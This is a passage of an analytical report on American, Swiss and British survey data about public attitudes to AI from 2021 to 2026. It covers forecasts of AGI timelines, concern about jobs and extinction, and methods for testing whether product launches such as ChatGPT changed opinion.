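The second decision was to change how people entered those answers. In 2021, they typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already". In 2023, the codes were reversed. The researchers corrected for this when they prepared the data, and they describe it as a minor wording change. It may have mattered more if some people misread the instructions and typed 0 to mean "zero years from now". In 2021, that mistake would have been recorded as "never" and excluded from the median, while in 2023 the same answer counted as "already" and lowered the median. We don't know how many people made this mistake, but it would make timelines look shorter in 2023 even if nobody had changed their mind. The yes-or-no question about whether sentient AI exists didn't use these codes, and the share saying yes barely changed.

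Answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Pauketat and colleagues asked people in 2021 whether AI could ever be sentient, only about a third said yes. When they asked how many years it would take, most of those who gave a number said 20 or fewer. Asking for a number of years implies that AI will become sentient, and people who have never thought about it may give a round number that sounds reasonable.

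The shortest forecast came from the 2023 supplement, in which the median was two years for the first artificial general intelligence and five years for both the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. These medians again exclude people who said "never". The researchers left all three terms undefined to learn how people responded to the words themselves.

The order of these dates suggests that many people didn't understand the terms as researchers do. Specialists often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, so it would be odd for one to arrive three years before the other. Some people may have taken "general" to mean "general-purpose" and thought of something like ChatGPT, although the survey can't confirm this. Pollsters evidently didn't expect people to know the term. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010*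 (2023) explained it when asking 2,203 adults in April 2023 how much they had heard about AGI.

The public's median forecast in mid-2023 was two years, which meant mid-2025. It is impossible to settle whether that was right, because nobody told the respondents what would count. OpenAI used the term for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a respondent who had said "three years" could fairly claim to have been right by OpenAI's standard.

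### Earlier forecasts and those of AI researchers

Well before ChatGPT, many people already expected advanced AI to arrive soon. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported that the median American gave a 54% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2028. The survey defined this as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task, according to AI Impacts' list of opinion surveys. In a 2023 poll by the research company Public First, people on average expected a human-level AGI to arrive between 2023 and 2029.

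These two results, one from before the launch and one from after, point to roughly the same years. That is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT made the public think of advanced AI as close rather than remote. The evidence is weak because the questions used different definitions, and one asked for a probability while the other asked for a date. Repeating Zhang and Dafoe's question word for word would be a much better test.

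AI researchers changed their forecasts more sharply. Two large surveys, one in 2022 before ChatGPT and one in the autumn of 2023, asked people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year when unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. In little more than a year, the combined forecast for when this would have a 50% chance of happening moved from 2060 to 2047.

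The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. When the surveys asked when every human occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 date was about 70 years later than the one for machines outdoing people at every task, even though such machines could presumably do every job. That gap is more than five times the 13-year change in the every-task date between surveys. The change is still informative because the wording stayed almost the same, but neither question's date is a reliable guide to what researchers expect. The second survey had about four times as many participants as the first, and like AIMS, the surveys compared groups of people rather than following individuals.

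Even after their forecasts moved, the researchers expected powerful AI much later than the public did. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, the public's median guess for human-level AI was 2028, nearly 20 years before the researchers' date. Some of that gap comes from differences in method. AIMS left out people who thought human-level AI would never arrive, while researchers with the same doubts could give low probabilities for every year, which pushed their combined date later. The public were also given no definition of human-level AI, while the researchers were told to think of every task. But part of the gap is probably real. The 2019 survey gave the public a demanding definition and let them state a probability, and the typical answer was still a better than 50% chance by 2028.

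## How beliefs about AI's risks changed

Between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, people in the United States and Switzerland became clearly more wary of AI. In American surveys since then, the share of people who expect AI to destroy jobs has grown, general concern has levelled off, and concern that AI could end the human race has fallen and then risen again.

### From before ChatGPT to the summer of 2023

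AIMS, one of the few surveys on risk conducted both before and after ChatGPT's launch, found a rise in the share of Americans who thought AI might harm them. The most detailed study from outside the United States, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland between 20 January and 12 February 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 between 26 July and 22 August 2023. A polling firm filled quotas for age, gender and language region and then weighted the answers.

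Respondents first read an explanation of AI that listed voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition as examples, with an instruction to ignore film machines such as Skynet. They then considered seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing applicants for an interview, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make the decision and chose how much control a human should keep.

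| Average over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding is "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI deciding is "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI may decide if a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI may decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Outright rejection rose six points, but the combined share answering "not acceptable at all" or "rather not acceptable" rose only from 47% to 52%. Part of the change may therefore have come from people who already disliked the idea and now rejected it completely. The researchers' opening chart shows significant falls in average acceptance for four of the seven decisions, while their text reports five. Demand for human control rose significantly for five decisions. By summer 2023, about 40% wanted no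 AI involvement in the most serious decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a therapy.

These answers reflect what people want more than what they expect, since someone may want a person to be accountable for a prisoner's release no matter how accurate the software is. The rise in refusals is consistent with a growing belief that AI is risky, but the main questions didn't cover how often AI would get a decision wrong.

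Baumann and colleagues also conclude that gaps between groups widened. University graduates' acceptance held fairly steady while people with less education became more critical. French speakers' acceptance of AI in medical decisions fell. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, and men's only for loans. The evidence for wider gaps is weaker than for the overall fall, because a significant fall among women and a non-significant one among men can differ by chance. After allowing for other traits, graduates scored 0.04 higher on the five-point acceptance scale in 2022 than people with advanced schooling but no degree, and 0.15 higher in 2023. The standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.17 on this 0.11 increase, so it could easily be noise. The average gap between men and women was too small to distinguish from zero in either year.

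Local politicians in the United States changed their forecasts more sharply. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one.

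The change was 20 points, and with about 500 people in each wave, chance alone would rarely produce one of more than six. It was also a change in an actual forecast. But the published shares are unweighted, so they describe the officials who chose to reply. If ChatGPT made worried officials more willing to answer a survey about AI, the change would look larger than it was.

The officials' support for regulation also rose, from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Other forecasts in the study combine the two waves, so they can't show a change. For example, 48% of officials across both waves expected fewer local jobs by 2050, and 17% expected more.

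Pew Research Center's surveys help date the rise in Americans' concern about AI, because one took place two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. In the first week of November 2021, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited, in a survey of 10,260 people that worded the question slightly differently from later years (Pew Research Center, 2022). The figure was 38% among the 11,004 adults surveyed from 12 to 18 December 2022 (the news site Science & Enterprise reported the sample size). It was 52% among the 11,201 adults surveyed from 31 July to 6 August 2023 for Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023).

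Nearly all of the rise therefore came in the first seven and a half months of 2023, or in the last days of 2022. Over those months, the share with equally mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were more excited fell by five. Polls taken a month before the launch and two weeks after it would probably have found no change.

Concern about AI rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about it, and from 39% to 58% among people who had heard a little. The spread of awareness doesn't by itself explain the overall increase, because the share who had heard a lot grew by seven points, to 33%, and that group was less concerned than people who had heard only a little.

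### Flat totals after 2023

The table below shows results from the main American survey series from 2023 to the summer of 2026, drawn from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup, Quinnipiac University (2026) and several YouGov polls. Pew surveyed between 3,488 and 11,201 people in each wave, with the fewest in the latest. Gallup surveyed 3,270 people in 2026 and Quinnipiac 1,397. YouGov has surveyed about 1,100 people in each poll since late 2024.

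| Series | Answer counted | Results | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) | Flat |
| Pew | AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 64% (Aug 2024), 71% (June 2026) | Rose |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) | Fell, then recovered |
| Gallup | AI will reduce jobs within 10 years | 75% (before 2025), 73% (2025), 79% (May 2026) | Flat, then rose |
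| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026) | Rose |
| Quinnipiac | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (Apr 2025), 70% (Mar 2026) | Rose |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (Apr 2026) | Rose, then flat |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (Apr 2026) | Fell, then recovered |

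In June 2026 only 9% of Americans told Pew they were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021. The concerned share had barely moved since August 2023, but this stability comes from age groups moving in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, by Colleen McClain and Eugenie Park, gives the share who were more concerned than excited at each age:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
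|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

All four age groups became more concerned between December 2022 and August 2023. Over the next three years, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. An age group in one of these waves may contain only about 600 people, which puts the margin of error for a change at about six points. Small year-to-year changes therefore mean little, but the two three-year changes are too large to be chance.

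Some of the rise among adults under 30 may come from people who were too young for Pew's adult sample in 2023. They were 18 to 20 in 2026 and made up about a quarter of the group aged 18 to 29.

Opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats also offset each other, so the national figure alone makes it look as if opinion on AI settled in 2023. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025, compared with 59% and 46% two years earlier. Among Democrats, the share had been 31% in 2021. By June 2026, it was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans, according to Roser.

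Answers to Gallup's question about whether AI does more harm than good split by age in the same way. Among adults under 30, the share who thought it did more harm was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The national share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Since the share rose among people under 30, who make up about a fifth of adults, it must have fallen by roughly 13 points among older adults. By 2026 the share among older adults had risen only part of the way back, and the national share was near its 2023 level again largely because of the increase among the young.

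It is less clear why Gallup's total dipped in 2025 while Pew's did not. One possible reason is that Gallup asks what AI does now, while Pew asks how its growing use makes people feel. Someone who had found chatbots harmless so far could have given Gallup a less critical answer than before and still told Pew they were just as uneasy. Gallup also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was 27% in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

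### Rising forecasts of harm

Quinnipiac polls found people more pessimistic about AI's future effects in March 2026 than in April 2025. The share who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points for daily life and by ten points, from 54% to 64%, for education. Part of both increases came from a drop in the share with no opinion. The share who said AI already affected their day-to-day life a lot or some did not rise over the same period (53% in 2025 and 50% in 2026), even as the share who had used AI to research a topic grew from 37% to 51%.

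In YouGov's poll of 27 November to 3 December 2024, 35% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be positive and 34% expected them to be negative. YouGov (2025) found 30% and 40% on 5–7 March 2025. The poll of 27–30 June found 26% and 47%, which YouGov (2025) describes as part of a steady increase in negative views. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a change between two polls has to exceed about 5.6 points to be statistically significant. The six-point rises in negative views from December to March and from April to June are only slightly above that threshold, but the 13-point rise over the whole period is well above it.

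The share expecting positive effects was less steady. It was 36% in the poll of 23–25 April 2025, higher than in the March or June polls, according to YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025). In the poll of 31 March to 2 April 2026, 31% expected positive effects and 46% expected negative ones, according to YouGov's *AI* (2026). These results were slightly more favorable than those of June 2025, but the difference could be due to chance.

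People who used AI every week were much more hopeful than others, but they became more negative too. The share of weekly users who expected AI to harm society rose from 17% in March 2025 to 27% in June. Weekly users also grew from 28% to 32% of adults in those months, so some of the change may reflect who had joined the group.

Comparing YouGov's 2026 poll with a Pew survey from six weeks earlier shows how much wording can affect these levels. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. Forty percent expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one, about half of YouGov's positive share. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" as a middle answer, and 31% chose it. YouGov's middle answer was "neither positive nor negative", and 17% chose it. "Equally" suits people who see large effects on both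 sides, while "neither" suits people who see hardly any. Differences between Pew's random sample and YouGov's volunteers may also have affected the results.

Answer order is less of a worry. Pew varies it for its questions about jobs and concern. YouGov's published results list the same answers in the same order each time, so any advantage from coming first would probably affect all its waves alike.

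### Jobs

American polls agree more closely on job losses than on any other AI risk. In 2026, all three pollsters with random samples found more people expecting AI to reduce jobs than in their previous polls. The share rose seven points at Pew in almost two years, six at Gallup in one year and 14 at Quinnipiac in eleven months. The pollsters asked about different time spans, and Quinnipiac specified none. Gallup's figure had slipped from 75% to 73% in 2025, so most of the increase came in the year up to May 2026.

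Young adults' views changed the most in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. In Pew's 2024 survey, 61% of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, a smaller share than among people aged 30 to 64. By 2026 their share had risen to 73%, closing the gap. Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who thought AI would create jobs fell from 14% to 5% in one year.

This is also where concern about AI and expectations about its effects diverged most clearly. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of people in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited went from 51% to 52%, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose seven points. Among people aged 50 to 64, the concerned share fell nine points even as the share expecting job losses rose three. The excited share in that age group rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the change must have been towards mixed feelings. Both questions were needed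 to detect the growing pessimism about work and the calmer mood.

Workers were much less worried about their own jobs. YouGov asked employed Americans whether they were concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay, and about 35% said yes in July 2023, March 2024, August 2024 and June 2025, as did 36% in spring 2026. Quinnipiac asked workers a narrower question, whether AI might make their job obsolete, and the share who were very or somewhat concerned varied more, from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The nine-point rise since April 2025 is probably real, but the six-point rise since 2023 is close to what chance could produce with about 900 workers in each poll.

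The share of American workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in spring 2026. The 17-point drop is too large to be due to chance alone, but no other series on jobs fell like this, and concern about losing one's own job didn't change. Something about the June sample or questionnaire may explain the drop.

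### The end of the human race

Since the spring of 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity. The series starts with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

| Date of poll | People | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 40% |
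| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | 47% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | – |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 49% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | – |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 38% |

Concern fell by about ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose almost to its starting level by the spring of 2026. A dash in the table means that YouGov's reports of that poll don't give the figure. The trade site MarketingProfs brought the December 2024 result to a wider audience and also reported that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 isn't comparable with this series, because its question covered any potential threat to human survival.

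The question's place in the questionnaire changed over the years. In the first poll it came third, after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about pausing AI development that quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". In 2026 it came near the end of a long survey, after people had rated their concern about ten other harms drawn at random from a list of fifteen. Either placement could push answers up.

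YouGov checked the first of these effects within days. It moved the question about a pause to after the extinction question, dropped the question about superhuman intelligence, listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, and first let people say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, which 10% did. The result was again 46%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because YouGov made several changes at once, and one that lowered concern could have hidden one that raised it.

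The fall in concern between November 2023 and December 2024 is less certain than the rise that followed. The November 2023 poll covered all adults, while the later ones seem to have covered only citizens, and the question was probably part of a longer questionnaire by then. The four polls since December 2024 are much more alike, and concern rose by nine points across them, well beyond the margin of error of about 5.6 points.

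Concern about extinction followed a similar pattern to answers to YouGov's question about society. From December 2024 to June 2025, extinction concern rose seven points and the share expecting negative effects on society rose 13, and both then held steady. Pew's measure of general concern, by contrast, stayed near 51% while extinction concern dipped and recovered. The two concerns also varied with age in opposite directions. In August 2023, 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. In April 2023, 30% of the oldest group and 60% of the youngest were concerned about extinction.

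General concern about AI and concern about extinction also move in opposite directions with AI use. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users are more optimistic about AI's wider effects. A shift among older people who rarely use AI could therefore raise general concern a lot while barely changing extinction concern.

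Answers about extinction also seem to depend on how people feel about catastrophe in general. In the April 2023 poll, 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66% of Americans, and AI ranked fifth of nine threats. News of a war or a pandemic could raise or lower the AI figure without changing anyone's view of AI. YouGov compared the nine threats only once, so it is unclear whether concern about the others also dipped in 2024.

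Naming a cause also appears to raise the figure. When the same poll asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than for AI alone, even though AI is only one possible cause. Similarly, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI in spring 2026. That four-point difference is small enough to be chance.

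The phrase "concerned about the possibility" is also ambiguous, because some people may take into account how likely extinction is, while others consider only how terrible it would be. The latter could answer "very concerned" at odds of one in a million. Questions about likelihood avoid this problem, but no pollster seems to have repeated one. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June 2026 thought extinction because of AI was likely. The drop from 44% to 27% is weak evidence that opinion changed, because the samples and questions differ and YouGov asked about AI as one item in a list of threats.

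In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank it among them. People may not hold this belief firmly, because nothing in daily life confirms or refutes it. Their views on jobs and education can draw on things they see, such as an employer cutting staff or a student handing in a chatbot's essay. Their views on extinction rely mostly on warnings, so concern could rise and fall with the attention those warnings get. Concern was highest in the April 2023 polls, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders publicly called for a pause in AI development. That fits the explanation, but seven polls in three years are too few to confirm it.

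## Whether the releases caused the changes

People in the United States and Switzerland were warier of AI in the summer of 2023 than in early 2022, and ChatGPT came out in between. It is tempting to conclude that the launch made them warier. That follows only if four other things are true:

1. Both surveys asked the same question, and people understood it the same way.
2. Both samples represented the population equally well.
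3. Opinion wasn't already moving in that direction before the launch.
4. Nothing else happened between the surveys that could have changed people's views.

### Seventeen months in Switzerland

The Swiss study was better than most at keeping its question and samples consistent. Baumann and colleagues used the same definition of AI both times, and the same polling firm recruited and weighted both samples. In 2022, 24% of the people who started the survey gave up and 10% failed an attention check, compared with 22% and 6% in 2023. Differences that small probably explain little of the rise from 18% to 25.5% in the share who wanted only humans to make the decisions.

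Baumann and colleagues accept that part of the change may reflect a new public idea of what counts as AI, even though the wording of the questions stayed the same. Their second questionnaire also added a question about ChatGPT, which the paper describes before the questions on acceptance. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they were reminded of ChatGPT just before they judged whether AI should make decisions about loans or prisoners.

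With only one wave before the launch, nobody can tell whether opinion was already changing. ChatGPT came out about ten months after the first wave and eight months before the second. If the share wanting only humans to decide had grown steadily between the waves, about four of the 7.5 points would have come before ChatGPT's release.

The last condition plainly fails. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also came out between the two waves, as did GPT-4, and technology leaders called for a pause in AI development. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often. Baumann and colleagues therefore associate lower acceptance with a "generative AI boom", and they add that the study doesn't clarify the causal mechanisms.

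The AIMS survey has the same problem over a similar interval. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* places the 2023 wave about 11 months after public attention to sentient AI took off and four months after ChatGPT's release. The rise in attention coincides with Google engineer Blake Lemoine's public claim in June 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. A change in beliefs about sentient AI between 2021 and 2023 could have come from either event.

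### Extending the earlier trend

One way to deal with an earlier trend is to measure it. In an interrupted time series, researchers take many readings before an event, work out where the trend was heading, and check whether the later readings depart from it. The usual equation is

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀)*D* + error

where *Y* is the share giving an answer at time *t*, *t*₀ is the date of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The first two terms describe the old trend. The number *c* is the sudden jump at the event, and *d* is the change in the slope afterwards. If the event did nothing, both should be close to zero.

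Pew's figures allow a crude comparison with the earlier trend. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, and a line through those two figures reaches about 38.6% by August 2023. The actual share was 52%, about 13 points higher. The margin of error on that gap is roughly 3 points if weighting widened it as much as in Pew's 2021 survey.

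The trend appears to have changed after December 2022, but the earlier trend is based on only two readings. A line fits any two points perfectly, so there is no way to check whether the earlier trend was straight. Two readings also can't show seasonal swings or whether one month's opinion tends to resemble the last. Even a long series can't separate the effect of a launch from that of another event in the same month.

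### Comparing people interviewed just before and just after

A second design, described by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, uses a surprise event that happens while a survey is under way. The researcher drops everyone interviewed on the day of the event, then compares people who answered before it with people who answered after it. Since nobody saw the event coming, the date of each interview should be unrelated to it, and the event should split respondents almost at random.

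Comparing interviews from before and after a release shows the release's effect only under two assumptions. The first, called excludability, is that the interview date affects answers only through the release. Another event in the same week would violate it, as would a trend already under way. The second, called ignorability, is that the same kinds of people are interviewed early and late. This is often false, because people who are at home all day or interested in the topic answer sooner. In a survey about AI, enthusiasts might reply in the first week and reluctant people in the third, which would make a launch in the second week appear to have made opinion more negative.

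Muñoz and colleagues tried the method on the terrorist attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, which took place during the French fieldwork of the European Social Survey. Satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack. But those people were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. Muñoz and colleagues narrowed the comparison to 20 days on either side, which left 310 people and removed most of these differences. After they reweighted the two groups to match, there was still a gap of 1.07 points.

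They also recommend looking for effects where there should be none. Pew Research Center's *When the unexpected happens, what's a survey researcher to do?* (2019) gives an example from South Korea, where the first summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un took place about two weeks into a telephone survey. Confidence in Trump was 43% before the meeting and 48% after it. Confidence in Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, who wasn't involved, was 10% both times. That makes it less likely that the later respondents were simply more favorable to foreign leaders.

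Many researchers skip such checks. Of 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 tested whether the two groups were alike, 11 examined the trend before the event and only 6 tried a false date. Skipping these checks can lead to many false positives. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 42 million tests on survey data from 40 countries, using dates on which no event of interest had occurred. The standard method should find a "significant" effect in about 5% of such tests, but it did so more than twice as often.

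The design also fits AI launches badly because people hear about them at different times. Nearly everyone in France heard about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack within hours, but someone interviewed on 3 December 2022 counts as "after ChatGPT" even if they first heard of it in February. Muñoz and colleagues treat this as a problem of compliance, and advise reading the result as the effect of having had the chance to hear about the event. For a product that spreads by word of mouth, that effect could be near zero in the first fortnight and large by the spring. A wider window gives the news time to spread, but other events in that window may also affect people's answers.

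Launches aren't always surprises, either. Google showed Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before subscribers could use it, so some people may have reacted before the launch date. Companies also choose their launch dates and may time them around other news.

### A survey that was under way when ChatGPT appeared

One survey of public attitudes to AI seems to have been under way when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. For the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the polling firm Kantar surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain, drawn from a panel it had recruited at random. Fieldwork began two weeks before the release and continued into December.

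The institutes treat all the answers as showing opinion before the surge of interest in chatbots. That is probably close to the truth, because few people in Britain can have known much about ChatGPT in its first weeks. But a later press release, Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), describes the survey as carried out before ChatGPT's release, which isn't quite right. In that survey, 62% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and the release compares this with 72% in the new one. The gap covers the whole period since late 2022, including every launch and news story.

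The institutes have published the 2022 data, so it may be possible to compare answers from before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November, but there are several obstacles. Kantar sent the questionnaire first to 500 people, then to the rest of the main sample and finally to reserves, so late respondents are more likely to be reserves or people who put off answering. The survey also asked about 17 specific uses of AI, from cancer scans to driverless cars, and Real World Data Science's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) notes that ChatGPT wasn't among them. Most of these questions went to only half the sample, or roughly 2,000 people. If a quarter of them answered after the launch, a difference would have to exceed about 5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and more after weighting.

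Comparing the 17 uses would at least help check whether the launch caused the changes. A launch might change opinions of virtual healthcare assistants, which resemble chatbots, but it shouldn't change opinions of robotic vacuum cleaners. If both changed, the more likely cause would be a difference between early and late respondents.

A pollster can also set up a better comparison in advance. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) split its summer survey into two parts, known as replicates, and interviewed 652 people on 16–28 June and 668 on 7–19 July. If the split was random, as it normally is with replicates, the groups interviewed before and after any event in the eight days between would have been comparable. None of the launches listed earlier fell in that gap, and with samples of that size only a change of about 7 points or more would have been detectable.

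### What the timing suggests

Pew's mid-December 2022 survey comes closest to measuring opinion at ChatGPT's launch. Concern was one point higher than 13 months earlier, and the margin of error on that change was about 2 points. Unless Pew's small wording changes hid a rise, the launch had no large effect on general concern in its first two weeks.

This is evidence against an immediate reaction but not against a slow one. Two surveys in Germany have the same limit. The second came so soon after ChatGPT's release that many people may not have had time to encounter it, according to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*. A survey taken that early can miss an effect that takes months to build.

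GPT-4 and the call for a pause came in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before Pew Research Center found the 14-point rise in August. In May, a public statement by AI researchers and executives compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to human survival. These events could be separate causes of the rise or part of ChatGPT's effect. Muñoz and colleagues use the term "collateral events" for reactions that the original event sets off, such as a government's response to a terrorist attack. The pause letter fits that description fairly well, since its signatories were reacting to the kind of system that OpenAI had just made famous.

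If OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT, the pause letter probably wouldn't have appeared when it did, and much of the 2023 news coverage probably wouldn't have appeared either. In that sense, the launch and its consequences together probably caused a good part of the rise in concern. Pew's survey waves can't show whether people became more concerned because they saw or tried ChatGPT itself.

The Swiss results strengthen the broader claim a little. Wariness rose in two countries with very different politics, so a purely American cause can't fully explain the rise. The common cause could be a product available in both countries or a worldwide wave of news about AI, whatever prompted it.

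### Measuring opinion every day

Jones came closest to collecting the data needed for an interrupted time series. Starting in 2020, he asked Americans every week how much they opposed or supported the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 82 weeks the average never fell below the neutral value of 4, and it was 4.48 in mid-April 2022. He stopped the survey that month, seven months before ChatGPT was released.

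His daily series began on 18 April 2024, leaving a gap of almost two years that includes the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new series also words its question differently, asking how far people agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" and scoring the answers from −3 to +3. Average support in the first 30 days was 0.99 points above neutral, compared with 0.48 in the last weekly reading he reported. Measured support was therefore higher after ChatGPT than before, but the new wording alone could have produced that difference, because people tend to agree with statements.

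The daily series covers the launches of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, but Jones doesn't test whether any of them had an effect, and with 11 respondents a day the data could show only a large one. The margins he reports for men and women imply that individual answers typically lie about 1.6 points from the average. Comparing the 330 people questioned in the month before a launch with the 330 in the month after therefore gives a margin of error of about 0.25 points. Support fell by about 0.5 points over the two years, so a launch would have had to cause about half of that fall within a month to be noticeable.

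Jones did find that support rose by about 0.4 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then fell by about 1 point a year. The estimated date has a standard error of 19 days, so the turn could plausibly have come at any time from mid-March to late May. None of the launches listed earlier falls in that window, but smaller ones do, including the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in late March and its reasoning model o3 on 16 April. The window also includes the US government's announcement of sweeping tariffs on 2 April. The method assumes that opinion changed direction once and abruptly, so it would have produced a date even if the change had been gradual and had no specific date. Jones calls the analysis speculative.

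Extending a trend past the turning point can mislead. An earlier version of *Americans' Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reported 4,067 respondents and a reliable increase in support over the previous year. The survey reached 11 people a day, so that sample ends in late April 2025, almost exactly when the increase stopped. A researcher who extended that trend and looked again only after GPT-5 came out on 7 August would have found support about half a point below the forecast by early September, and GPT-5 would have seemed to be the reason. But about 0.4 points of that shortfall would already have been there the day before the launch.

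Jones also published a forecast in June 2026 that could serve as a baseline for the latest models. He predicted average support of +0.01 in December 2026 and negative support in 2027. A month of interviews has a margin of error of about 0.17 points, so only a reading well below the forecast would suggest that events in the autumn had added to a decline already in progress.

### Other explanations

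In YouGov's figures for 2025, changes in opinion don't follow launches closely. The share of Americans expecting AI's effects on society to be negative rose by six points between December 2024 and March 2025, a period that includes the release of DeepSeek-R1. It rose by another six between April and June, when none of the listed launches took place. GPT-5 reached all ChatGPT users in August, but the next spring the share was one point lower than in June. Launches may have contributed to these changes, but other factors probably did too.

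News coverage is the strongest candidate explanation for the changes in 2023. People can read about AI without using it, coverage grew greatly in those months, and much of it was alarming. Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made the Swiss more sceptical. Their second survey is consistent with this, since 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT but only 45% had tried it. The third wave of the British government's tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that many people recognised risks to human survival from AI, and attributed this to how visible the idea had become in the months before. Neither study compared people who saw the coverage with similar people who didn't, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

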